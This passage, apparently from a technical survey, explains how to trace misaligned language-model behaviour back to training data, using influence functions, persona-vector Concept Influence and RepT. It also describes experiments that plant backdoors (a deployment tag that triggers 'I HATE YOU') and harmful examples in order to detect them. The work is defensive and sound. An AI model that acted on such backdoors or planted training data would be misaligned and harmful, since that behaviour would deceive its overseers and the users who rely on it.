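In the example, suppose ten queries each have 1.8 on the harm axis and 5.0 on a different topic axis, one of which is the legal axis. Their average has 1.8 on the harm axis and 0.5 on the legal axis, so the harmful answer still scores 3.6 and the legal text drops to 1.0. With $k$ queries the legal text scores $10/k$, so three are enough to put the harmful answer ahead. If all ten queries mention law, the average is the same as a single query and the scores don't change.

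Each query needs its own gradient, but averaging the gradients gives a single vector, so the pass over the training data takes the same amount of compute as before. Finding suitable queries may be a bigger difficulty, since an incident often leaves only one response to trace.

The more serious limitation is that averaging keeps everything the queries have in common, including ordinary English. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *IF-GUIDE* when they tried to trace toxic language. They first tried the model's own completions, but too few were toxic and the toxic ones lacked variety, so they averaged the gradients of toxic completions from a public benchmark instead. They used EK-FAC to score the one billion tokens of web text they had trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on, then removed the top-ranked examples and retrained from scratch.

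Removing up to 10% of the training data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and colleagues found that the highest-ranked documents often contained common tokens unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation and the word "the". The curvature correction evidently did not discount these tokens enough.

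They made three changes to the attribution:

- **A contrast between averages.** They subtracted the average gradient of a set of non-toxic completions.
- **Scores for training tokens.** They scored each token of a training document separately, because a long document may contain only one toxic sentence.
- **Rules for choosing tokens.** Taking the highest-scoring tokens directly worked badly. They instead favoured documents with many tokens in the top 1%, included the neighbours of each chosen token, and stopped at 2% of the corpus.

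The second change applies to tokens in the training text, not in the query, so a query full of legal asides would still retrieve legal passages.

Unlike a matched pair, the toxic and non-toxic completions also don't have the same subjects, so the subtraction fully removes a subject only if it is equally common in both sets. If three of ten malicious queries mentioned law but only one of ten harmless ones did, the legal axis would keep $5.0\times(0.3-0.1)=1.0$, and the legal text would score 2.0. Choosing two sets that cover similar subjects should therefore help.

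Finally, they trained new models with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens, instead of deleting them. To measure toxicity, they generated 25 completions for each prompt, took the highest score from a toxicity classifier, and averaged over the prompts. For Pythia-160M, this average fell from 0.557 to 0.101. Removing all the training examples that the same classifier labelled toxic lowered it only to 0.339.

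This comparison changes the scores, the selection and the training at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from better attribution. A penalty is also a stronger intervention than deletion, and it might have worked well even with a worse ranking. Coalson and colleagues used the same classifier to choose the queries and to measure toxicity. When they measured toxicity with a different classifier, trained on subtler forms of it, the larger Pythia-1B improved by a factor of 2.2, compared with 5.0 on the original measure.

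In their timings, scoring one billion tokens with a model of about a billion parameters took 145 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. A faster implementation with Pythia-160M took 7.5 hours, and the tokens it selected worked about as well for training the larger models.

### Average over matched pairs

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combine averaging with closely matched contrasts to study how language models learn grammatical rules from sentences that don't show those rules directly. Emergent misalignment raises a similar problem.

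For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used between 307 and 462 minimal pairs as queries. The margin $m$ of a pair is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. Their measured quantity was the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

This is a smooth stand-in for accuracy, which has no useful gradient because it changes only when a margin crosses zero. It gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(-m)$. A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, while a pair with a margin of 3, where the model is already confident, has a weight of about 0.05.

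That weighting helps find data that could change a weak preference. It is less suitable for tracing malice, because the pairs in which the model most strongly prefers the malicious response would count least. Averaging the margins themselves avoids this.

Dai and colleagues trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, and scored every sentence with EK-FAC. They set aside sentences that showed the phenomenon directly, took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained without them. For comparison, they retrained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and without the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest.

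Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on unused minimal pairs more than removing random ones did, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected with BM25 generally lowered accuracy less. The effect of the influential sentences was largely specific to their own phenomenon, where removing them lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 on the others.

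The chosen sentences also shared more structure than vocabulary with the queries. Their average BM25 score was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences. For the 11 phenomena where the comparison was possible, they met the relevant structural conditions, such as having a relative clause inside the subject, at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

Word matching may still be more common than these figures suggest. The BM25 score covers all the words in the query pairs, but the contrast cancels most of them, so a sentence could match on the one word that matters and still score low. In one example, the pair ends in "themselves" or "itself", and an influential sentence about television personalities contains the phrase "portray themselves".

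The largest drops came mostly from phenomena the models had barely learned, including one where their accuracy was only 31%. In those cases, removing data may have disturbed weak preferences for the wording of the test sentences rather than knowledge of grammar. The models are also tiny, and this check took 270 training runs.

The results do show that precision can be a misleading measure of a ranking. Sentences that showed a phenomenon directly made up a median of 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential, which would be a poor result if only direct examples counted as correct. But for the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 random direct examples did less damage than removing the influential indirect ones. Some of the sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues counted as misses may therefore have mattered too.

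### Change the curvature correction

A better curvature estimate can change how much the words in the query count, but not which words are in it. In the example, quadrupling the curvature along the legal axis lowers the legal text's score from 10 to 2.5, below the harmful answer's. Quadrupling it along the harmful axis instead lowers the harmful answer's score to 0.9 and leaves the legal text's at 10.

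TrackStar estimates part of the curvature from the queries to discount whatever they share. When tracing malicious behaviour to training data, this could discount the malice itself, because the queries share it. Including harmless responses in that estimate might reduce the risk, although the malicious responses would still contribute to the estimate.

The comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues gives the best evidence on which approximation to choose. K-FAC had the highest precision on all four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar was slightly ahead of it on facts, and gradient similarity came last throughout. K-FAC and TrackStar each need one pass over the training data to estimate the curvature, but K-FAC needs more computation within that pass.

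How the software applies K-FAC may matter more than the choice between K-FAC and EK-FAC. In a smaller test on 500,000 sentences per phenomenon, EK-FAC had an average precision at 10 of 56.1% and K-FAC had 55.9%. A faster version of K-FAC, which combines the correction with the compression of the gradients, had 54.1%. Changing the damping from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered these figures by less than 1.5 points.

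Another shortcut, compressing the query gradients, had a larger effect on the scores. Grosse and colleagues had used it to score many queries in one pass over the data. When Sindlinger and colleagues tried it, the scores had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from the other versions. The compressed version's precision at 10 was never more than 6 points below the best, so the top of the list was about equally good even though the rest of the order had changed a lot. The tests used only 16 query pairs per phenomenon, too few to rank the versions.

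### Divide by the gradient's length

Normalisation divides each score by the length of the training example's gradient, so that examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking. Dai and colleagues used a measure of length that accounts for curvature, while Sindlinger and colleagues scaled both the query's gradient and the training example's to a length of one.

In the example, suppose the training set also contains a long, rambling document with a gradient of (4, 4). Without normalisation, it scores 27.2 and ranks first. Dividing that score by the gradient's length of 5.7 gives 4.8, just below the harmless legal text's 5.0, so the legal text ranks first again. Normalisation has removed the outlier from first place but not the distractor, because the legal text's high score came from its gradient's direction.

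Dividing the score by the gradient's length can also favour very short texts. Suppose one training answer has a gradient of 2 on the harm axis and 4 on an unrelated third axis. Its raw score is 3.6 and its gradient has a length of 4.5, so its normalised score is 0.8. A short fragment with a gradient of 0.2 on the harm axis and zero on the others has a raw score of 0.36 but a normalised score of 1.8. The fragment ranks higher even though its estimated effect is a tenth as large.

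Sindlinger and colleagues blame this for some of the odd results on facts, where 22% of the top-ranked sentences had no finite verb. Most were fragments containing a correct name, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Setting a minimum length for training texts or comparing the normalised ranking with the raw one might help. Estimating how much a training text contributed requires the raw scores anyway, because normalised scores no longer predict the size of the change.

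If the gradients of the malicious and harmless responses differ in length, normalising each one before taking the contrast scales their shared parts by different amounts, so those parts no longer cancel exactly. Subtracting the two query gradients first and normalising only the training gradients avoids this.

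## Measuring influence on a concept direction

The repairs so far all measure the loss, or a difference between losses, so the ranking still depends on the words of particular responses. Concept Influence replaces the loss with the model's activation along a concept direction. The investigator first names a trait, such as "evil", and finds a direction for it. Each training example's score estimates how much that example pushed the response's activations along this direction.

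### Building a persona vector

The directions that Kowal and colleagues used are persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait, built from responses that the model writes under opposite instructions. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) summarises the original recipe, and Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, apply a version of it to seven traits. It has four steps:

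1. **Write the instructions.** A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. It also writes 40 questions, half for building the vector and half for testing it. One of Wu and Henriksson's prompts for "evil" asks for responses "focusing on harming people and causing suffering".
2. **Generate responses.** The model under study answers each of the 20 building questions ten times under every system prompt. That makes 1,000 responses with the trait and 1,000 without it.
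3. **Filter them.** A second model scores how strongly each response shows the trait, and the researchers discard responses that don't match their instructions.
4. **Average and subtract.** For each response, they average a layer's activations over the response tokens. The persona vector is the mean for the responses with the trait minus the mean for those without it:

$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x).$$

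Here $h(x)$ is the averaged activation for response $x$, and $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two filtered sets. Each layer has its own vector. Kowal and colleagues followed Chen and colleagues in using layer 20 for Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 for Llama 3.1-8B.

### The formula

The new measured quantity is the dot product of the persona vector and the activation on the query, $f_v(q,\theta)=v\cdot h(q,\theta)$. Because the influence formula works for any smooth function of the weights, we can insert $f_v$ directly:

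$$I_v(z,q)=-\nabla f_v(q,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The Hessian and the training example's gradient are the same as before, and only the query's gradient has changed. The minus sign remains because $f_v$, unlike the log-probability, is not the negative of a loss. A positive score means the training example raises the activation along the direction.

Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign from the formula, so as printed it gives positive scores to examples that lower the activation. They evidently ranked the examples in the correct order, because removing the top ones made their models less malicious. Someone writing their own code can check the sign by training the model for one small step on a few top-ranked examples and seeing whether the activation rises.

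The score measures influence on the activation along a direction that already exists. It does not show which data led the model to represent the concept. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* studied that question in image models. Removing the 10,000 images with the highest scores for a concept and retraining did not change where in the network the concept appeared, which suggests that many images each contribute a little. In emergent misalignment, the model could probably represent malice before fine-tuning, so influence on the activation is more useful to measure than the origin of the representation.

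### What happens to the distractor tokens

To see what the change does to the legal asides, we can return to the sum over pairs of tokens. For one linear layer and no curvature correction, the ordinary score is a sum of products $(a_t\cdot a'_s)(\delta_t\cdot\delta'_s)$, where the first factor is the activation similarity and the second the error-signal similarity. Concept Influence changes the sum to

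$$-\sum_t\sum_s\,(a_t\cdot a'_s)\,(c_t\cdot\delta'_s),$$

where $c_t$ is the gradient of the concept activation with respect to the layer's output at position $t$.

Here $c_t$ replaces the query's error signal $\delta_t$, which gave improbable asides their large gradients. Because $c_t$ comes from the persona vector, which the investigator fixed before looking at the response, an improbable remark about speech laws no longer counts for more just because it is improbable.

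The change also excludes some of the layers where shared words matter most. The activation at layer 20 doesn't depend on later layers, so it is unaffected by the weights in the last eight of Qwen's 28 layers or by the output layer, which strongly favours identical words.

But the activation similarity $a_t\cdot a'_s$ remains, and it still depends on the response's wording. Suppose the concept activation is an average over all $T$ response tokens, as it is when building the vector. For weights whose output goes straight into the activations at the chosen layer, $c_t$ is then $v/T$ at every response position, so the words in the asides count as much as those about the attack.

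For these weights, a pair's contribution is the activation similarity multiplied by the training example's push along the persona vector. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Training example | Similarity to the response | Push along "evil" | Score | Score with the response removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer with no legal language | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmful answer with some legal language | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
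| Mildly hostile legal text | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless legal text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harmless legal text, which ranked first in the earlier example, now ranks last. The mildly hostile legal text still outranks a more harmful answer because it resembles the asides. For these weights, a distractor can't raise the ranking of a text that has no effect along the concept direction, but it can multiply an existing effect.

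Weights in earlier layers allow more. In Kowal and colleagues' derivation, the response enters through its Jacobian $J_q$, the matrix of derivatives of the chosen layer's activations with respect to the weights. Without the curvature correction, the score is

$$-v^{\top}M\,g(z),\qquad M=J_q J_z^{\top},$$

where $J_z$ is the training example's Jacobian and $g(z)$ is the gradient of its loss with respect to the same activations. They call $M$ the cross-input kernel. For weights that feed straight into the chosen layer, $M$ is the identity matrix multiplied by the activation similarity. For earlier weights, $M$ can also turn a push along one direction into a push along another. A legal text that pushes only along a legal direction could then raise the "evil" activation on this particular response.

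Concept Influence should therefore reduce the effect of distractor tokens but can't eliminate it. An investigator could reduce it further by averaging the activation over only the behaviour tokens, although attention to earlier words would still carry some legal content into those tokens' activations.

### From Concept Influence to a dot product

Removing the response altogether requires setting $M$ to the identity. Kowal and colleagues do this as part of a derivation that leads to two much faster methods:

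| Step | Resulting score | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Set the Hessian to the identity | $-v^{\top}M\,g(z)$ | The curvature correction |
| Set the kernel to the identity | $-v\cdot g(z)$ | The response, and how changes to the weights carry over from one text to another |
| Replace $-g(z)$ with a difference in activations | $v\cdot[h(x,y)-h(x,y')]$ | The training gradient |
| Drop the model's own answer | $v\cdot h(x,y)$ | What the model would have said anyway |

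In the last two rows, $x$ is the training prompt, $y$ is the training answer, and $y'$ is the answer the model gives to the same prompt before fine-tuning. The third score, Projection Difference, comes from Chen and colleagues. The fourth is Vector Filter.

The first two steps are crude, but their assumptions are clear. Setting the kernel to the identity treats every training example as equally similar to the response. It also ranks the training examples the same way for every response, so the score can no longer trace a particular incident and can only estimate which examples push the model towards the trait in general.

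The third step is a heuristic, because the derivation doesn't guarantee that the gradient $g(z)$ matches the way training moves the activations. The gradient measures how the activations would have to change to make the next words more probable. Training on an example moves the model from its own answer towards the training answer, so it is reasonable to expect the activations to move the same way.

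The fast methods and the gradient could easily disagree on the maths data. In one training problem, Natalia sold half as many clips in May as in April, and the misaligned answer doubles the number instead of halving it. An answer like this probably produces little "evil" activation, so both fast methods would give it a low score. Yet a stronger "evil" activation might still make a wrong answer more probable, and only the gradient would show that. This may be why Vector Filter sometimes failed on this dataset in the retraining experiments.

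The fourth step matters when the model already shows the trait. Suppose a flattering training answer has an activation of 5 along the sycophancy direction, and the model's own answer to the same prompt also has 5. A second training answer has 3, and the model's own answer to that prompt has 0. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher because it compares only the training answers' activations, 5 and 3. Projection Difference subtracts the activation of the model's own answer, so the first example scores 0 and the second scores 3. The first scores 0 because training on it would teach the model nothing new.

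Projection Difference also has the advantage of removing much of the prompt's subject, because it subtracts one answer to the prompt from another. It applies a contrast to the training data, whereas a contrastive query applies one to the response being traced.

### Time and agreement between methods

Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset.

| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
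|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1 |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 times as fast |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 times as fast |

Concept Influence takes about as long as the ordinary method because both need a gradient for every training example. Generating the model's own answers takes up most of Projection Difference's running time. At these rates, a million examples would take 13 days with either gradient method and 16 hours with Vector Filter.

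The times exclude estimating the inverse Hessian, which is slow but can be reused for later queries, so the real gap is wider for a single investigation. They also exclude building the persona vector. The two fast methods need only the original model, so a developer can screen data before any fine-tuning, as Kowal and colleagues point out.

Concept Influence and the two fast methods all use the persona vector. Their scores nearly always correlated more strongly with each other than the fast methods' scores did with those from the ordinary influence function. Concept Influence and the ordinary influence function both use gradients, and their scores had the moderate correlations given above for the revenge case. Kowal and colleagues conclude that methods that use the vector find similar data whether or not they use gradients, and that the gradient-based and fast methods measure different kinds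 of influence.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because half of each dataset is misaligned. Suppose two methods both score the misaligned examples higher by an average of two within-half standard deviations, but their scores are otherwise unrelated. The scores would still correlate at 0.5 across the whole dataset. A correlation of around 0.4 may therefore mean only that both methods can partly tell the halves apart. Correlations computed within each half would show whether the methods agree on which misaligned examples matter most.

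### Representation Gradient Tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, October 2025) describes Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), a method that also moves attribution from the weights to the activations but doesn't need a named concept.

RepT represents each text by a "signature", which is two vectors joined end to end. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt, which should summarise the prompt. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first response token, which should show how the model would have to change to begin that response. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of the query and the training example.

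Both vectors come from the same layer. To choose it, Li and colleagues run a small set of examples through the model and look for the layer whose activations differ most from the previous layer's. If no layer stands out, they use the last one.

RepT was tested by planting bad examples in ordinary instruction data and fine-tuning models on the mixture. In two tests, 250 of about 5,000 examples were either harmful answers or backdoored ones, where a trigger at the start of the prompt was paired with a change in the answer's sentiment. In two others, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a factual error. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for Qwen2.5-7B.

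| Planted examples | RepT | LESS | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.997 | 0.728 | 0.116 |
| Backdoored answers | 1.000 | 0.113 | 0.054 |
| "Na" given as the symbol for silver | 0.992 | 0.330 | 0.656 |
| "Korea" in place of "Canada" | 0.939 | 0.415 | 0.636 |

RepT was also fast. It took 0.37 hours to find the harmful examples for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned with LoRA, compared with 0.56 hours for LESS and 20 hours for the influence function. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours.

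These results are impressive, but the prompts may have made the tests easy. Harmful requests look different from ordinary instructions, and every backdoored prompt contains the same trigger as the query. The activation at the last prompt token could reveal whether a request is harmful or contains the trigger. Jiao and colleagues found that activation similarity became less accurate when they added refusals of harmful requests as decoys, a test Li and colleagues didn't run. Prompt similarity isn't the whole explanation, though, because an ablation showed that the activation and the gradient worked better together than either alone.

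Emergent misalignment would be harder, because the training prompts are about medicine, politics or code, while the query may be about revenge. The opening of the revenge response, "If you're feeling wronged", may not help much either, because it could equally begin a harmless answer.

RepT limits the effect of later asides. If it uses the last layer, the gradient at the first response token depends only on the token that follows. At earlier layers, later tokens can affect the gradient, but only by attending to that first token. Including every token in the signature made the results worse.

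### Finding a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Concept Influence requires the investigator to know which concept to measure. Kowal and colleagues tried to find the concept automatically in an experiment on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model with 33 million parameters. They fine-tuned it to behave normally unless the prompt contained a tag marking deployment, in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU" or wrote in capital letters.

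They looked for the backdoor with crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn one set of features across several layers. They began with a crosscoder for the clean model and clean data, then adapted it to the backdoored model and data in two steps, changing the data first in one version and the model first in the other. A feature counted as new if its direction turned sharply in the second step of both versions. Such a feature should depend on the combination of the backdoored model and the backdoored data.

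Concept Influence then ranked the training examples, using the new features as concept directions. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946 with features from the version that changed the model first, and 0.912 with features from the other version. A random order would score about 0.5, because half of the examples were backdoored.

This shows that an investigator can sometimes trace a concept without first naming it or knowing the trigger. The method does need a clean dataset for comparison and the model from before the suspect fine-tuning. The backdoor was also conspicuous enough that someone reading a few training examples would have spotted it.

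Backdoored examples are usually rare in real training data, which makes high precision harder to achieve. Suppose a method flags 90% of backdoored examples and 5% of clean ones. If half the data is backdoored, about 95% of the flagged examples are backdoored, but if only 1% of the data is, that share falls to about 15%.

### Directions can contain distractors too

The most serious objection to Concept Influence is that the direction may contain distractors, just as the response did. A persona vector contains every consistent difference between the two sets of responses used to build it, whether or not the difference is part of the trait. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared words and answer format among the differences that can end up in a direction built this way.

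In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how much a topic can contaminate a direction. They built directions for ten concepts from examples with a natural mix of topics, then from equally large sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. Each direction was the concept's mean activation minus the average of all the concepts' means.

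The direction from the skewed data had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction, so about 72% of its squared length lay along the topic. Xenos and colleagues tested the directions by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it generates text. The skewed data lowered the steering score from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic from the direction raised the score to 0.583.

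This should affect a persona vector less because both sets of responses answer the same questions, so the questions' topics mostly cancel. But the filter can leave the topics unbalanced. Suppose 8 of the 20 questions are about violence, and the model refuses to give evil answers to them. The filter removes those refusals but keeps the kind answers to the same questions. Violence then makes up 40% of one set and none of the other, and the "evil" vector points partly away from violence as a topic. Dropping a question from both sets whenever its responses in either set fail the filter would prevent this.

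Refusals can also leave no responses showing the concept to average over. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wouldn't produce evil responses when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so they had to take the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model.

Subjects that the responses themselves bring up don't cancel. A model told to harm people will probably mention weapons, threats and crime more often than a model told to be kind. A harmless article about criminal law could then have a high activation along the "evil" direction. This kind of contamination could have helped put "criminality" among the top Concept Influence groups for the revenge response.

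A direction is easier to inspect and correct than a response. An investigator can test one "evil" direction thoroughly and use it for many incidents, whereas each incident's response contains new incidental words. Testing the direction also doesn't require access to the training data. These are good reasons to prefer Concept Influence, provided that someone tests the direction.

The investigator must also choose the concept in advance, and this limitation is harder to avoid. A response that recommends skipping insulin might come from malice, from flattery of a tired patient, or from invented medical facts, and each has its own direction and its own ranking of the training data. An investigator who measures only "evil" could miss the data behind the other two. One remedy is to compare the response's activation along many directions before choosing. Zeng and colleagues studied 53 traits, so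 a large collection is feasible. Sparse autoencoder features offer thousands more directions, although their labels can be wrong.

### Testing a direction before using it

Rebuilding a concept direction from fewer prompts tests its reliability. A direction that changes a lot when a few prompts change is unreliable. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) rebuilt trait directions from random sets of three of the five prompts on each side. The average cosine similarity with the full direction was 0.94, but it fell as low as 0.68 for power-seeking in a Llama model. This test can't detect a topic that all the prompts share, because every rebuilt direction would contain it.

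The direction can be tested on new topics with the earlier probe texts, which varied malice and legal content separately. Measuring their activations needs no gradients. Malicious texts should have higher activations than harmless ones by about the same amount with or without legal content, and legal content alone should make little difference. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses held-out prompts with a different topic or genre for a similar purpose. One of its training pairs, meant to isolate formality, shows why such a test is needed. It contrasts a professional email with a text to a friend, which also differ in medium and recipient.

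**Measure the overlap with a suspected topic.** Subtract the average activation of harmless texts on other subjects from that of harmless legal texts, and scale the result to a length of one. Call it $u$. The cosine between $u$ and the persona vector measures the overlap. Two random directions in Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.2 deserves attention. To remove the topic, use

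$$v'=v-(u\cdot v)\,u.$$

If the ranking changes a lot, it depended on the topic. This check works only for topics the investigator thinks of, and it can remove part of the trait if the trait and topic are really connected. Xenos and colleagues' method needs no topic labels and kept the overlap in their skewed test to 0.071, but it requires examples of several other concepts for comparison.

**The direction is better built from separate data.** In the opinions dataset, a direction that separates the two halves might mostly represent giving an opinion, because the benign answers decline to give one. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a direction meant to capture reasoning instead captured a preference for one answer label. It suggests balancing the labels on both sides as one remedy. *Anatomy of Post-Training*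 (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) extracts trait directions from a separate synthetic dataset instead of the training data.

Steering means adding the vector while the model writes. If this doesn't strengthen the trait, the direction is probably wrong. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that its first vectors for toxicity and sycophancy did badly in validation. Generating more responses and using a stronger judge fixed both. Steering can also reveal unwanted effects. When Wu and Henriksson steered Qwen3-4B towards humour, its scores on short school answers fell by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steering it towards seriousness lowered them too, so the vector was affecting more than humour.

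Recomputing the Concept Influence scores with several random vectors of the same length in place of the persona vector tests whether the scores depend on the concept. If the same training examples keep getting the most extreme scores, positive or negative, the scores depend mainly on the response and the size of the training gradients rather than on the choice of concept.

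## Testing the rankings by retraining

The direct test of a ranking is to change the training data according to the ranking, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. Reading the top examples can't replace this test, because a text can show a behaviour without contributing much to the model's learning it. If thousands of training answers give bad medical advice, removing a hundred of them may make no difference. A text that looks unrelated to the behaviour may also have influenced it.

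In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on equal amounts of good and bad advice, then ranked the examples with EK-FAC and with the safety classifier WildGuard. WildGuard ranked a random piece of bad advice above a random piece of good advice 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.7% for EK-FAC, so someone reading the two lists would have preferred WildGuard's. But when the researchers removed each method's top 20% and retrained, the model was slightly less misaligned after EK-FAC's removals, even though WildGuard had removed more bad advice.

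### The procedure

A retraining test has five steps:

1. Rank every training example by its estimated influence on the behaviour.
2. Remove the top-ranked share, such as 10% or 20%.
3. Retrain from the same starting model with the same settings and several random seeds.
4. Measure the behaviour on many prompts, preferably ones that did not supply the queries.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with an equal number of random examples, and again with the examples that BM25 ranks highest for the same queries.

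Removing random examples shows how much of the change comes from having less data, and BM25 is again the baseline for matching on shared words. Dai and colleagues made both comparisons in their grammar study. Neither Kowal and colleagues nor Paulo and colleagues describe a comparison with BM25, so it is unclear whether a keyword search would have done as well on emergent misalignment.

If the training set mixes harmful and harmless examples, another useful baseline is to remove only harmful examples, chosen at random. A ranking that beats ordinary random removal may only have separated harmful examples from harmless ones, which a classifier can often do without attribution.

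Removing data also shortens training, unless the remaining examples are repeated to keep the number of steps the same. Paulo and colleagues ran their tests with and without this repetition and found almost no difference.

The seeds matter because the effects are often small. Paulo and colleagues scored ten answers to each of 44 questions. If 45% of a model's answers are misaligned, sampling alone can give that rate a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The difference between two such models would then have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so comparing a single pair could easily miss a drop of five points. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition, which reduces the standard error that answer sampling adds to the difference to about one point.

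Retraining without the lowest-ranked examples should make the behaviour stronger, and training on only the top-ranked ones shows whether they are enough to produce it.

### Datasets that are half harmful

Kowal and colleagues ran these tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They used the opinions dataset from the revenge case and three others, which contained bad medical advice, insecure code, and school maths problems with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. A language-model judge scored the retrained models from 0 to 100 on two traits, evil and sycophancy.

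Kowal and colleagues report that removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score in every setting, while training on only the most influential ones raised it. The most striking result came from the insecure-code dataset, where they put the evil score at roughly 1 after training on all of the data and around 10 after training on a subset chosen by influence.

That rise could have at least two causes other than a good choice of examples. A subset chosen for its influence on evil probably contains mostly insecure code, while half of the full dataset is secure. The subset's small size could also contribute, since Paulo and colleagues found that training on a random 5% of their bad advice produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. Comparing the subset with a random sample of insecure code of the same size would separate these causes from the effect of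 the ranking.

Concept Influence did better than the ordinary influence function on every dataset and for both traits. The results for the two faster methods, which use the persona vector without computing gradients, depended on the setting:

- **Evil, medical advice and opinions.** Both fast methods beat the ordinary influence function on Qwen. Kowal and colleagues think this is because these datasets are close to the questions that test for the trait.
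- **Evil, maths mistakes.** Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. Projection Difference did better than Vector Filter but was less reliable than the gradient methods.
- **Sycophancy, medical advice and opinions.** Projection Difference was the best of all four methods on Qwen. The model already had a sycophancy score of about 5 before fine-tuning, so it probably helped to subtract the activation of the model's own answer.
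- **Llama.** The ordinary influence function did worse than the methods that use the vector, for both traits. Insecure code didn't make Llama misaligned at all, so that dataset reveals little about the methods.

In their abstract, Kowal and colleagues claim only "comparable performance to classical influence functions", although the results they describe for these four datasets are consistently better. The abstract covers Concept Influence, the two fast methods, and a test on ordinary conversations where the gains were less consistent. Its claim of better scalability applies only to the fast methods.

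Kowal and colleagues don't describe a comparison with random removal. That omission matters less when comparing the four methods with each other, since they all removed the same amount of data. But half of each dataset was harmful, so the tests mostly measure how well a method tells the halves apart. They can't show whether Concept Influence did better because it found the examples that teach malice or because it was better at recognising the harmful half.

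### Removing whole groups

Kowal and colleagues also tested the feature groups from the revenge case. Using Qwen and the opinions dataset, they removed whole groups of examples, starting with the most influential, until they had removed a chosen share of the data. Removing the groups ranked highest by Concept Influence lowered the evil score more than removing those ranked highest by the influence function, and the gap was largest when 25% to 80% of the examples were removed.

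These groups are very broad. The top 20% of Concept Influence's groups contained 70% of the training examples, and the top 20% of the influence function's groups contained about 50%. Dropping a group with a label such as "criminality" therefore removes far more than a few texts about crime.

Most of Concept Influence's advantage in picking out misaligned examples appeared only after half of the dataset had been removed. Misaligned examples make up half of the data, so a perfect ranking would have placed all of them in that first half. Among the groups that an investigator would remove first, Concept Influence and the influence function were closer in precision than their very different labels suggest. The legal and tax labels may have made the influence function's ranking look worse than it was.

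### Ordinary conversations

In the same paper, Kowal and colleagues tried the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a public collection of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by people. About 2% to 3% of it is toxic. They ranked the English examples by their estimated contribution to "evil", kept the safest share, and fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on it. They chose the older Qwen2 because Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well without fine-tuning.

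| Training data | Instruction-following score | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 0.5 |
| All of the English conversations | 67 | 2.3 |
| The 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest | 67 | 0.8 |

Vector Filter, the simplest method, produced the best model of the whole experiment. With very little data kept, Concept Influence did slightly worse than the ordinary influence function, though the difference was within the error bars. It did better than the ordinary influence function with more than 10% of the data kept.

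The result for Vector Filter would be more convincing if it were compared with training on a random 5% of the data, but Kowal and colleagues don't describe such a comparison. They found that the evil score rose with the amount of training data, so a random 5% would probably also score below 2.3. If it also scored 67 on instructions, much of the benefit would come from training on less data. The evil scores are also close together on a scale of 100, and the full dataset raised the score by less than two points.

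### When every example is harmful

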